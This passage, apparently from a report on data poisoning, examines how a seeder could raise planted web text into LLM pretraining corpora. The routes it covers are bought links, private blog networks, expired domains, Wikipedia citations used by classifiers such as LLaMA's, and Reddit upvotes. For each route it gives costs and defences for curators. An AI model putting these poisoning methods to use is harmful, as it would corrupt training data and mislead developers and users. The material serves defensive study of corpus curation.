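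Van Goethem and colleagues tracked the links' effects using Citation Flow, a commercial score from 0 to 100 for the strength of a site's incoming links. The cheap and mid-priced link packages produced no apparent improvement, and at least one site's score fell. All four expensive packages raised the score at first, but after two months three of the four sites scored lower than when they started.

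On Google, the expensive packages brought no apparent improvement, and two of the sites that received them fell in the results. On Bing, four sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place, including one whose links had cost $6. Van Goethem and colleagues say that 12 packages are too few for firm conclusions about bought links in general. All 12 sites received links, so there was no control group to show how much the rankings would have changed without them.

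These results can't be applied to Common Crawl's ranks, which the study didn't measure. A search engine can ignore a link it classifies as paid, or penalise the site that bought it, and the researchers suspect that Google did so. Harmonic centrality treats paid links the same as any others, so a link that doesn't improve a site's Google ranking could still raise its centrality in Common Crawl's graph.

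The $6 packages may therefore be the most worrying. One placed links in user profiles on university and government sites, which can be very well connected. If such a profile is on a host as central as the newspaper in the example, a link costing about 23 cents would be worth as much as one from the host's front page. This would only work if the crawler fetched the profile page, which is unlikely on a large site with many unvisited pages, and if Common Crawl counted links marked "nofollow". A front-page link is much more likely to meet both conditions, but none of the 12 packages offered anything like that, so the study doesn't show what it would cost.

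An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers could create some similar sites, give a random half of them links of known types, and look up all of them in each new release of the graph. They would have to follow the sites for several months, checking how many pages Common Crawl fetched from each and how many of those survived the filters of an open corpus. The results would also show whether a higher rank is worth paying for, since the crawler may fetch most of a small site anyway.

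### Private blog networks

Running such a network costs much more than buying a few links from one. Van Goethem and colleagues estimate that one seller had about 1,544 domains and spent $20 a month on each, or roughly $31,000 in total. Hosting was available for $5, but this seller spread its sites over many providers, presumably to hide that they were connected. At $20 each, the 67 farm sites that match the newspaper's link in PageRank would cost about $1,300 a month, and a farm of 10,000 would cost $200,000.

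The seller could afford this because it had many customers. The researchers estimated its income at $172,000 a month or more by multiplying 3,520 new links by the price of its cheapest package. That may be far too high, since each package included at least ten links and some of the 3,520 could have belonged to the same customer. Sharing is still clearly cheaper, because a seeder who rents a few links pays a small part of the network's costs. However, the owner could remove the links or lose the whole network to a search engine's penalty.

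The sites are designed to pass as genuine. Their pages had a median of 833 words, compared with 395 on the other sites in the study, so they wouldn't fail a filter for short pages. About 78% of the domains appeared to have had a previous owner, often one whose incoming links still existed, compared with 48% of the other sites. (Both figures are upper bounds, because any change in the registration details counted as a new owner.)

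Private blog networks can be detected more reliably from the customers they link to than from the features of their sites alone. Van Goethem and colleagues trained one classifier on site features, such as how similar the pages look and how their links are worded. Of the sites it flagged, 88% belonged to private blog networks, and it found 74% of the sites that did. Both figures rose above 98% when they added features based on which other sites linked to the same customers. A network's owner can rewrite the text, but the sites have to keep linking to customers because those links are what the owner sells.

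The classifier flagged 3,552 of 52,777 sites. The researchers started from networks they had bought links from and followed the links outwards, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole web, and the method could miss a network that shares no customers with the known ones. It would be especially likely to miss a private farm built by a seeder who sells no links.

Most customers seem to have wanted ordinary commercial advantages, and businesses were the largest group, at 38%. But of 25,271 domains that gained links from these networks during a 35-day period, 1,081 later served malicious content such as malware or phishing pages, after an average delay of 138 days. A seeder could likewise collect links to a harmless site and add the planted text once the site's rank had risen, so a curator who checked the site before then would find nothing wrong.

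The researchers had to crawl 5.8 million pages to see which sites linked to each other, but Common Crawl publishes that information for its whole graph. Curators can therefore search for groups of sites that link to the same obscure customers. The safest response is to ignore the links from such a group when computing ranks. Penalising the sites they point to is riskier, because anyone can buy links to a site they don't own. When Google penalised a large network in 2013, it penalised the customers too, and Van Goethem and colleagues note that this makes bought links a way to damage a competitor. If a curator did the same, a seeder could get an honest site excluded by buying a package of links to it.

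## Expired and aged domains

A seeder who needs links from well-connected sites can buy a domain that already has them. Domains expire when a business closes, a project ends or an owner forgets to renew. Other sites usually keep their links to the expired domain, and whoever registers it next benefits from them.

### What happens when a registration lapses

A domain's owner registers it for a year or more and must renew it to keep it. For endings such as .com and .org, the rules for expired domains are set by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. *Domain-Z*, by Lever, Walls and colleagues, reports that the registrar (the company that manages the registration) must try to warn the owner twice before the expiry date and once after it. The registrar typically deletes the domain from the internet's directory within 45 days of expiry, and the website stops working. The owner then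 has 30 days to recover the name, usually for a higher fee. Five days after that, anyone can register it, so the whole process can take about 80 days. Country endings such as .ca have their own rules.

A registrar can sell an expired domain before deleting it. Once a domain is deleted, companies called drop-catchers use automated systems to register valuable names within seconds of their release. *Panning for gold.com* (Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, 2018) reports that hundreds of thousands of domains expire every day and that the vast majority have no value. In the first half of 2026, the security company Infoblox observed more than 50,000 drop-caught domains a day under generic endings such as .com. These made up nearly 20% of the new registrations it saw there, so a newly registered domain has often had an earlier owner.

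### What the buyer inherits

Suppose Anna published her tide articles on her own domain for ten years and then let it lapse. A newspaper still links to the domain, an allowlist still includes it, and a few Wikipedia articles still cite it. These references all identify the site by its domain name, so they now add to the reputation of whoever registers that name.

The existing links to a domain may be the most valuable part of what its buyer gets. In the earlier example, one link from a newspaper added as much harmonic centrality as 15 million farm sites. The buyer of Anna's domain gets such a link without the newspaper's agreement, which helps explain why private blog networks use so many previously owned domains. The domain's rank may not fall while the site is offline, because Common Crawl's graph includes hosts that the crawler has found only through links on other sites.

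A domain can also keep a good or bad reputation after it changes owners. Lever and colleagues point out that harmless domains often stay on allowlists after a sale because the lists' maintainers don't learn of it. In 2013, Facebook blocked links to a domain that the makers of a Christian film had bought to promote it, because a previous owner had used the domain for spam. Such cases may be common, since 73,564 (23%) of the 320,009 domains that Lever and colleagues collected from eight public blocklists expired after a blocklist had added them.

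The buyer may also acquire the domain's age. A curator might trust older sites more, on the theory that a seeder wouldn't prepare a site ten years in advance. But the registration date normally resets only if the registrar deletes the domain before the new owner gets it. A curator could instead use the date when a crawler first found the site, but no kind of sale changes that date. A rule that favours old domains would therefore disadvantage Anna if she started a new site, while a seeder could get around it by buying her old one. None of the four studies that tested links for selecting training text also tested age, so they provide no evidence that older sites have better text.

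### Lapsed domains in image datasets

The best-known attack using expired domains targeted images rather than text. Many image datasets contain only image URLs and captions, so users must download the images from the original sites. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace its images before the next download.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August to measure how much of each dataset was exposed. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it didn't exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then calculated how many images someone could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

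| Dataset | Year of release | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets tended to be more exposed, but new ones could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release someone could already have controlled 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000.

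Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 41,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. A narrowly targeted attack can require far fewer images. In a simulated attack, Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images and changed how the resulting model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

The attack works only if people still download the images, so the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and recorded the requests sent to them. The team counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have altered. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

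### Why a text crawl is different

Common Crawl stores the pages it fetches, so a developer who trains on a 2021 crawl gets the text that was on a site when it was crawled, even if the domain has since been sold. Someone who later buys the domain can affect only later crawls, and only if the crawler visits the site again. The domain's inherited rank makes another visit more likely.

Image datasets have a defence that doesn't work for new text crawls. Their maintainers can publish a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this. The check rejects many harmless files too, since sites often resize or recompress their images. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A new text crawl has no originals to check against, because it is meant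 to collect pages that have changed.

Stored snapshots don't completely solve the problem, because many corpora combine crawls from different years. A corpus like FineWeb could contain ten years of Anna's articles and one year of a seeder's from the same domain. If the curator weights the whole domain by its old reputation, the seeder's pages get the same weight as Anna's. Blocking the domain after discovering the seeder would remove Anna's articles too.

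Because a domain can change owners, a curator can give it a separate weight for each period. Common Crawl dates its web graphs, so matching each page with a rank from about the same time is fairly easy. However, a domain can keep its old high rank after a sale, so the curator also needs to know when the owner changed.

### How often buyers exploit an old reputation

Lever and colleagues use the term residual trust for the reputation that passes to a domain's next owner. They compiled 179 million domains that expired between late 2008 and mid-2015 and compared them with public blocklists and records of the domains that malware contacted. They found that 27,758 domains first appeared on a blocklist after expiring, and 238,279 were first contacted by malware after expiring. New blocklist cases rose from 784 in 2009 to 2012 combined to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

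Together, the two groups make up only about 0.15% of the expired domains, so most showed no sign of this kind of abuse. But the figure is weak evidence about seeding, because the lists covered threats such as malware and fraud rather than misleading text. It also doesn't show that the buyers wanted the domains' old reputation, since some may just have liked the names.

Public blocklists are a poor way to catch bad buyers. In Lever and colleagues' study, only 1.4% of the domains that malware contacted after expiry ever appeared on one. Checking a domain soon after a sale may not help either. The paper's text puts the average delay between expiry and the first sign of abuse at about a year, but its table gives 692 days for blocklisted domains and 911 for those contacted by malware.

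*Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, measured the traffic that expired domains still receive after someone buys them. In 2019 the team registered 201 lapsed domains for $1,464.64, or $7.29 each. They chose names that had once been busy but that drop-catchers had ignored. Over four months, the domains received 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses.

Most of the domains were of almost no use to an attacker. After bots were filtered out, only 7% of the domains got more than 1% of their visitors because of residual trust. A few got many such visitors, including a former file-sharing service that 2.5 million addresses contacted. Some of the domains had been popular but not reputable, since 21% had been gambling sites and 16% had been connected with crime.

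Residual trust didn't fade at a predictable rate. A former sports news site lost most of its remaining visitors in less than a month, but automated requests to several services stayed steady throughout. One cryptocurrency news site was still loading a script from one of the domains more than six months after the sale. Links in old articles probably outlast visitor traffic too, because they stay in place until someone edits the page.

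The experiment doesn't show what a domain with good links costs, because the researchers chose domains by how often computers had looked them up, and a busy site may have no links from newspapers. Drop-catchers favour domains with short names, high popularity rankings or a history in search engines, so a well-linked domain could cost far more than $7.29. That price is closer to a minimum than to a typical cost for someone planting text.

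### How quickly a resold domain loses its rank

Ranks in the link graph change slowly overall. Ostendorff compared graphs up to 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92 for both harmonic centrality and PageRank. The ranks are stable enough to use one graph to study crawls from different dates, which was the use he was testing.

Resold domains are too small a part of the web to affect these figures much, so the figures don't show how fast a single domain loses rank after being resold. If 1% of hosts swapped ranks at random and the rest kept theirs, the correlation would still be about 0.99. Every resold domain could lose its rank within a month without noticeably changing Ostendorff's result. A domain that disappeared from the later graph would have no rank to compare.

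The decline could be slow, because the new owner keeps any link that other sites don't remove, and many sites rarely check their old links. But it could also be fast, because each graph uses only three months of crawls, and the crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change. If the newspaper's link to Anna is in an article from 2016, the crawler may not fetch that article during those three months. The link would then be missing from the graph even though it is still on the newspaper's site. A link on the newspaper's home page would be much more likely to remain in the graph.

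Researchers could measure the decline by comparing how Common Crawl's published ranks changed from one release to the next for domains with known sale dates and for similar domains that kept the same owners.

### Detecting a change of owner

Domain registration records are hard to collect in bulk. Lever and colleagues report that registries commonly allow fewer than 1,000 queries a day from one computer. At 1,000 a day, checking each of the 119.7 million domains in Common Crawl's summer 2026 graph once would take about 328 years. Companies sell archives of these records, but Lever and colleagues considered them too expensive for most researchers.

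The records can also be misleading. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) warn that ambiguities in them make re-registrations difficult to study. Many owners use a privacy service that replaces their details with its own, so a sale between two of its customers may not show up in the records. An honest owner who starts using the service can look like a new owner. The registered owner also stays the same when someone buys the company that owns a domain.

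A cheaper method is to compare successive lists of all active domains under a top-level domain and note which names disappear, as Lever and colleagues did to find expired domains. This would catch many lapsed registrations but miss domains that owners sold directly, and probably many that registrars sold before deletion.

Lever and colleagues also built a program, Alembic, that looks in DNS records for signs that a domain has changed owner. For each date, it compares the days before and after and scores the change in the domain's hosting addresses, number of lookups, and administrator details. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the program adds the three together. The method needs frequent observations, and only 25.5% of 17,838 known ownership changes fell within a period that had enough data, so even a perfect score would have missed the rest. An owner who moves to another hosting company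 could also cause a false alarm.

A program could also compare a site's new pages with older snapshots and flag the site for review if its subject or language changes suddenly, such as when a school's website switches to gambling or from French to English. This would probably catch careless buyers, but a careful buyer could restore the old articles and gradually add planted text on related subjects, leaving no sudden change to detect.

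Legitimate sites also change often. When Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks, they found that 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one altered image within about five months of the dataset's release. They examined a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. In CC-3M, exact comparison flagged two domains that seemed to have been resold, but both still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse briefly and recompressed the images. Topic and language change less often than images, so the false alarm rate for text should be lower, but these results don't show by how much.

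### Resetting a domain's reputation

When a curator learns that a domain has a new owner, the simplest response is to treat it as an unknown site. Lever and colleagues recommend this for allowlists, and suggest monitoring the domain until it is clear whether the new owner can be trusted. For link-based scores, the curator would also have to ignore links that existed before the sale. Otherwise the domain would regain most of its old rank at the next recalculation.

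A reset removes the reputation the seeder paid for, but it also penalises honest sales. If a publisher buys a respected local newspaper and keeps its staff, readers have little reason to trust it less, yet a reset would leave it with no more reputation than a new site. The curator could make exceptions, but someone would have to investigate each one. A seeder who hides the purchase avoids the reset, so the rule may most affect buyers who are open about it.

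Resetting bad reputations is a separate decision. It would have helped the makers of the Christian film, but it would also let a seeder clear a domain's record by faking a sale. This matters little for a blocklist, because the seeder could evade it just as easily with a new domain. The fake sale would be more useful if the old domain still had good links and the curator forgot to reset those too.

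Since March 2024, Google's spam policy has prohibited buying expired domains and reusing them mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value to users. One of Google's examples is casino content on a former primary school's site. The policy explicitly allows using an old domain for a new, original site that serves people.

Judging a buyer's purpose is fairer to honest buyers, but it is difficult if the planted text is well written and seems useful. Google's policy also offers curators little direct protection, because the company doesn't publish a list of the domains it penalises, and a penalty in its search results doesn't remove links from Common Crawl's graph.

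## Citations in Wikipedia as a mark of quality

Wikipedia's editors decide which sources to trust, and a curator can reuse their decisions in two ways. The curator can give credit to each page that a Wikipedia article cites, or use the cited pages as examples to train a quality classifier, which then scores every page by its text. Someone who plants a page can exploit the first method only if a Wikipedia article still cites the page when the curator collects the links. The classifier can also favor a planted page that Wikipedia has never cited, if its text resembles that of the cited pages.

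### The classifier behind LLaMA

Meta's first LLaMA models are the best-known case of filtering pretraining data with a classifier trained on Wikipedia citations. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) started with five Common Crawl snapshots and removed duplicates, non-English pages and text that a simple language model rated as poor. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages cited in Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded every page it didn't classify as a reference. The remaining text supplied 67% of the training data. Another 15% came from C4, an older web corpus filtered mostly by rules, so a page that failed the classifier could still enter the training data through C4.

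The LLaMA paper gives few details of its classifier, so Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) had to fill the gaps when they built *RedPajama*, an open reproduction of LLaMA's data. They extracted 38 million URLs from English Wikipedia, fetched 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier that uses only single words. They dropped pages that scored below 0.25, a threshold they chose because it made their corpus about as large as LLaMA's. The threshold is lenient. If the scores are probabilities, a page could pass even when it was three times as likely to be a random page as a cited one.

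A classifier that uses only single words ignores their order, so it would give Anna's article on tides the same score if all the words were shuffled. An earlier filter, which compared word sequences with Wikipedia's own text, would probably have caught the shuffled version, but a fluent planted article could pass both the filter and the classifier.

Not all developers who built on RedPajama used the data its classifier had filtered. Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, took RedPajama's arXiv and Stack Exchange sections, which the classifier had not filtered. The second version of RedPajama leaves most of the filtering to its users and supplies 46 quality measures, including a score for how closely a page resembles those Wikipedia cites. A curator could therefore still apply the test, though it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a corpus from 2025 or 2026.

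### Is Wikipedia the best model of good text?

Li and colleagues found a reason for curators to choose other examples of good text. They trained a version of their classifier on each of four sets of good text, kept the 10% of pages that each version scored highest, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Examples of good text | Core score | Score on a wider set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
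| Instructions with answers, and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| Mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts) | 34.7 | 18.7 |

Wikipedia came third, 5.3 points behind the instruction data on the core tasks. It came second on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but its score was only 27.0%, and guessing would give 25%. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on the core tasks. The two corpora differ in other ways, but selecting text that resembles Wikipedia may not have helped.

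The winning examples had an advantage because many of the test tasks are in question-and-answer form, like the instruction data. A curator who wanted a model to know more history might get a different ranking.

Li and colleagues also didn't test LLaMA's method. Their examples were Wikipedia articles, whereas Touvron and colleagues used the pages that those articles cite, and an encyclopedia entry about a flood reads very differently from the newspaper report it cites. The closest evidence is another of Li and colleagues' comparisons, which included the part of RedPajama that the cited-page classifier had filtered. Models with about a billion parameters scored 24.0 when trained on that text, 23.7 on C4, 25.1 on RefinedWeb and 31.1 on Li and colleagues' own corpus. RedPajama also used Common Crawl's ready-made text, which lowers scores, so the classifier may be better than this result suggests.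 A fair test would change only the examples.

### What each use rewards

A classifier trained on Wikipedia's references learns what cited pages look like, and many of them are news. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 40 of the 100 domains Wikipedia cites most are mainstream media outlets. Databases of films and baseball statistics also rank highly. The classifier therefore probably favours text that reads like a news report, which is what a manufactured news site publishes. Someone planting text in a corpus can get a score similar to that of the *New York Times* by imitating its style, without doing the reporting that earned the newspaper its citations.

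A curator can use citations directly to weight single pages or whole sites. RedPajama's 38 million cited addresses amount to less than 2% of the pages in one monthly crawl, so a curator would probably use them to give some pages extra weight rather than as the whole corpus. Crediting every page on a cited site would cover far more text, but a single reference would then give credit to pages that no editor has read. Five of the 100 domains that Wikipedia cites most are social networks or other platforms where users supply the content.

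Even a page from a bad site can be a reasonable reference. EUvsDisinfo's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* (2022) describes how the English article on Iran cited a site linked to Russian intelligence, but only for a press release that the site had republished. Treating the citation as a mark of quality for that page would do little harm, but extending it to the whole site would let propaganda into the corpus.

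Wikipedia's references contain information about the reliability of sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared them with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Among articles that exist in both, 0.6% of Wikipedia's and 5.5% of Grokipedia's cite a source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. Part of the gap arises because the blacklist is Wikipedia's own and Grokipedia's articles have about twice as many references. But Grokipedia also did worse on the expert ratings that Kondrup and colleagues used. A curator who counted citations from any encyclopedia, including AI-generated ones, would lose much of the benefit of human review.

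### Getting a reference past the editors

Anyone can add a reference to most Wikipedia articles, and anyone can remove it. Every edit is public, so an editor who notices one bad link can look up what else the same account has added. Euromaidan Press' *A network of shadowy editors promoted Russian narratives about Ukraine war* (2022) covers a British study of 86 editors whom Wikipedia had blocked for breaking its rules. The editors had made small wording changes that favoured the Russian government's view. The case shows that volunteers can catch subtle manipulation, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

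Popular articles get much more attention than obscure ones. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) found that none of the ten most-viewed articles on any topic cited a source that editors had deprecated or blacklisted. It also cites a finding that only 0.3% of visitors click on a reference, so readers do little additional checking. A seeder would have a better chance with an article that hardly anyone visits, and a simple direct rule would count a reference there as much as one in the article on Iran.

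Wikipedia's software enforces only one of the editors' lists, the spam blacklist, by rejecting any edit that contains a link to a listed site. Editors can still add sources that the community has merely deprecated, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources.

The other list, perennial sources, records the community's ratings of sources that editors have repeatedly argued about. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) counted the domains under each rating in March 2023.

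| Rating | Domains |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 184 |
| No consensus | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | 178 |
| Deprecated | 125 |
| Blacklisted | 569 |

Like the blocklists used to filter corpora, Wikipedia's list of source ratings misses almost every new site. In Triedman and Mantzarlis's data from October 2025, 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. Most of the remaining 84% presumably went to unrated sites. The data cover only articles that Grokipedia also has, which are mostly popular, so citations in the rest of Wikipedia may be worse.

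### How long poor references last

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues measured how long editors took to remove references to deprecated and blacklisted sources, comparing the year before each source was listed with the year after. The median fell from about 146 days to 45. The slowest quarter of removals took at least 248 days in the year before listing and at least 176 days in the year after.

These figures understate how long references last because they cover only references that editors eventually removed. The sources were also notorious enough to be listed, so a reference to an unknown site could last much longer.

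A short-lived reference may still be enough, because direct use of the citations depends on which ones are present when the curator copies Wikipedia. Weber and colleagues took their addresses from a single copy. If a curator takes one copy a year, a reference that lasts 45 days has about a 12% chance of being in it, and one that lasts 146 days has a 40% chance. A seeder who added several references to different articles would have a better chance, unless the editor who found one also removed the others.

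A curator could make this harder by counting only references that appear in two copies of Wikipedia made a year apart. D'Ignazi and colleagues provide some support for this rule. They trained a model to predict a domain's reliability rating from its editing history, not the site's content. How long the domain had stayed in articles was among the best predictors in every group of languages. For English articles on climate change, the model correctly identified 83% of unreliable domains and 80% of reliable ones.

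The result may be partly circular, though, because editors remove references to a source faster once it is listed as unreliable. A reference's short life can therefore be a consequence of the rating the model is meant to predict. How long references last may be less informative for sites that nobody has rated. The rule would also exclude pages about recent events, because their references are all new.

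### Weaker checks in other languages

The protection described so far exists mainly on the English Wikipedia. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that 12 of more than 300 editions had a list of perennial sources in May 2023, and that editors were actively maintaining only six of those lists. The study counted 1,156 domains in the English list, 211 in the Chinese, 60 in the Russian and 51 in the Swedish.

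The editions also disagree about which sources are reliable. English Wikipedia blacklists lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper that Russian and Armenian articles cite often. The *Daily Mail*, which English editors have deprecated, appears in 181 editions. Some of these differences reflect which sources are available in each language, and English-speaking editors aren't necessarily better judges of a Russian newspaper than the editors who cite it.

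Translation can also carry a poor reference from one edition to another. Among Uzbek articles that cite a source marked as deprecated or blacklisted on the English list, 73% were created by translation. Someone who plants a link that survives in one large edition may therefore get it copied into smaller ones without further effort.

Wikipedia's language editions differ in how thoroughly they remove citations to disinformation outlets. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, searched for references to four outlets linked to Russian intelligence and found 690 articles that had cited them at some point. By late 2021, 625 of these (91%) still did. The Russian, Arabic and Spanish editions had the most, whereas English editors had removed most of theirs after one editor's proposal led to a decision in December 2019. The search probably missed many articles whose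 links had already been removed, so the true share still citing these outlets is probably lower than 91%.

Weber and colleagues took references only from English Wikipedia, so a link in the Uzbek edition wouldn't have helped someone planting links to promote a site. A curator building a multilingual corpus would have to either trust editions with few checks or give less credit to sites in those languages.

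### References to the Pravda network

Many of these editions cite the Pravda network. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the lab and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites across 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

| Language edition | Links |
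|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |
| 35 other languages | 130 |

Most of the links lead to the network's oldest site, which covers Crimea. DFRLab regards some of the patterns as strategic, but the count doesn't show who added the links. Ukrainian articles cited the network in detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which its operators probably wouldn't want to publicise. Many editors probably cited a page they had found through a search. EUvsDisinfo likewise found nothing suspicious about when editors added the links in its set of 690 articles, or about the main contributors' other edits.

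Professional editors have made the same mistake. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages, including ones from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, treated the network as credible. Links from outside sites can also raise the network's harmonic centrality, even when the linking page debunks the article.

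For a curator, the danger depends on whether credit goes only to cited pages or to whole sites. If only cited pages count, citations in the English edition would give credit to at most 133 of the network's articles, fewer than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' trigger. If whole sites count, citations across the 44 editions would give credit to everything on 162 of the network's sites.

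The links are also a poor measure of what models learn from Wikipedia. Touvron and colleagues removed hyperlinks from the articles before training LLaMA, so the model could learn a false claim that an editor had copied into an article without being trained on the link beside it.

It is unclear how many of the links remain, since neither organisation appears to have published a recount. New links can still appear. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network was still republishing sanctioned Russian outlets in March 2026.

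### Dead links and new owners

An editor who cites Anna's article vouches for the page as it was that day. The page may later move or disappear, leaving the reference with a dead link, a problem known as link rot. If her domain lapses, a buyer can put different text at the same address and take over the reference without editing Wikipedia.

In the image datasets from 2022 that Carlini and colleagues studied, between 0.29% and 1.51% of the images were on expired domains. At those rates, roughly 110,000 to 570,000 of RedPajama's 38 million cited addresses would be on expired domains, though not all of these would be for sale. The real number could be higher, because many references are older than those datasets, or lower, because editors repair dead links. A curator could get a better figure by looking up the cited domains, as Carlini and colleagues did.

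In the learned use, one taken-over reference would hardly change the classifier. Weber and colleagues fetched the cited pages as they were in 2023, but they sampled fewer than 1% of the addresses, and a single bad page would be one of 300,000 examples. In the direct use, the buyer's page would get all the credit meant for Anna's. The curator can prevent this by using the page's text from a crawl made around the time the editor added the reference, since Wikipedia records the date of every edit.

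Editors often deal with link rot by citing an archived copy, which protects the reference only if the archive leaves the page unaltered. In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to blacklist Archive.today after finding evidence that its operators had altered archived pages. The operators had also used visitors' computers to attack a blogger's site. According to Villpress' *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*, about 695,000 links had to be removed. A curator who collected training text from those links would have depended on this one archive for all of it.

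## Upvotes as a filter on links

Reddit users post links to other websites and vote on each other's posts. Their votes cover many pages that no encyclopedia would cite, but someone trying to plant a link can get an upvote much more easily than a lasting reference in Wikipedia. OpenAI used these votes to choose the training text for GPT-2 in 2019, and a year later gave upvoted pages extra weight in training GPT-3.

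### From WebText to GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers had found quality problems in Common Crawl's text, and checking a whole web crawl by hand would have been far too expensive. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they instead collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). They took karma as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and poor text reduced the 45 million links to just over 8 million documents. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* adds that this cleaning also removed pages in languages other than English.

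OpenAI never released the resulting dataset, WebText, so other developers built imitations such as OpenWebText and OpenWebText2. OpenWebText2 uses a slightly different rule, which combines the scores of all the posts that linked to the same address. *The Pile* (2021) describes this rule and the 800-gigabyte training set that includes OpenWebText2. OpenAI also made a larger version of WebText, called WebText2, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes.

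| Corpus | Reddit posts up to | A link needs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | December 2017 | one post with a score of at least 3 | 8 million documents, 40 GB |
| WebText2 | October 2018 | one post with a score of at least 3 | 22.9 billion tokens |
| OpenWebText2 | April 2020 | a combined score of at least 3 | 17.1 million documents, 66 GB |

In GPT-3, WebText2 supplied 22% of the training mixture. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied 60%, although there was about 20 times as much of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that the model went through WebText2 2.9 times during training and through less than half (0.44) of the Common Crawl text. An upvoted page therefore had 6.6 times the source weight of an ordinary one. (The paper gives WebText2's size as 19 billion tokens, but 22% of the 300 billion training tokens is 66 billion, which makes 2.9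 passes only if WebText2 had the 22.9 billion tokens in the table.)

That weight would have helped a seeder, who would have needed 86 pages in WebText2 for the model to train on planted text about 250 times, compared with about 570 pages in Common Crawl. The real advantage could be smaller, because a model may learn less from one page repeated three times than from three different pages.

Votes also influenced which Common Crawl pages went into GPT-3's training data. Penedo and colleagues report that its quality classifier was trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books. A page that nobody had posted on Reddit therefore had a better chance of being kept if it resembled the pages that people had upvoted there. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes. *The Pile* also filtered its Common Crawl text with a classifier of this kind, and *AboutMe* (2024)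 indicates that the classifier's positive examples were all upvoted pages.

### Votes in newer corpora

Upvoted links supply too little text to fill a modern pretraining corpus. WebText2 has 22.9 billion tokens, about 0.15% of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Upvoted links are also less favored now as training examples for classifiers, since OpenWebText2 came last of the four sets Li and colleagues compared.

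Votes still help curators choose text from Reddit itself. For their classifier, Li and colleagues took questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive and paired each with its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. They kept a pair only if the question had a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer had a score of at least 5. The instruction data supplied 100,000 of the 200,000 good examples, so these pairs presumably made up the other half. One hundred planted answers would be 0.05% of the good examples, probably too few to change how the classifier scores other pages.

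*Dolma* (2024) describes a similar rule for the Reddit comments in its corpus. Its curators dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes because these are more likely to be buried deep in a conversation or to provoke emotional arguments. They also excluded anything moderators had removed, along with 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content. A planted comment would therefore have to get past both voters and moderators, if the moderators acted before the curators collected the text.

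### What a score of 3 means

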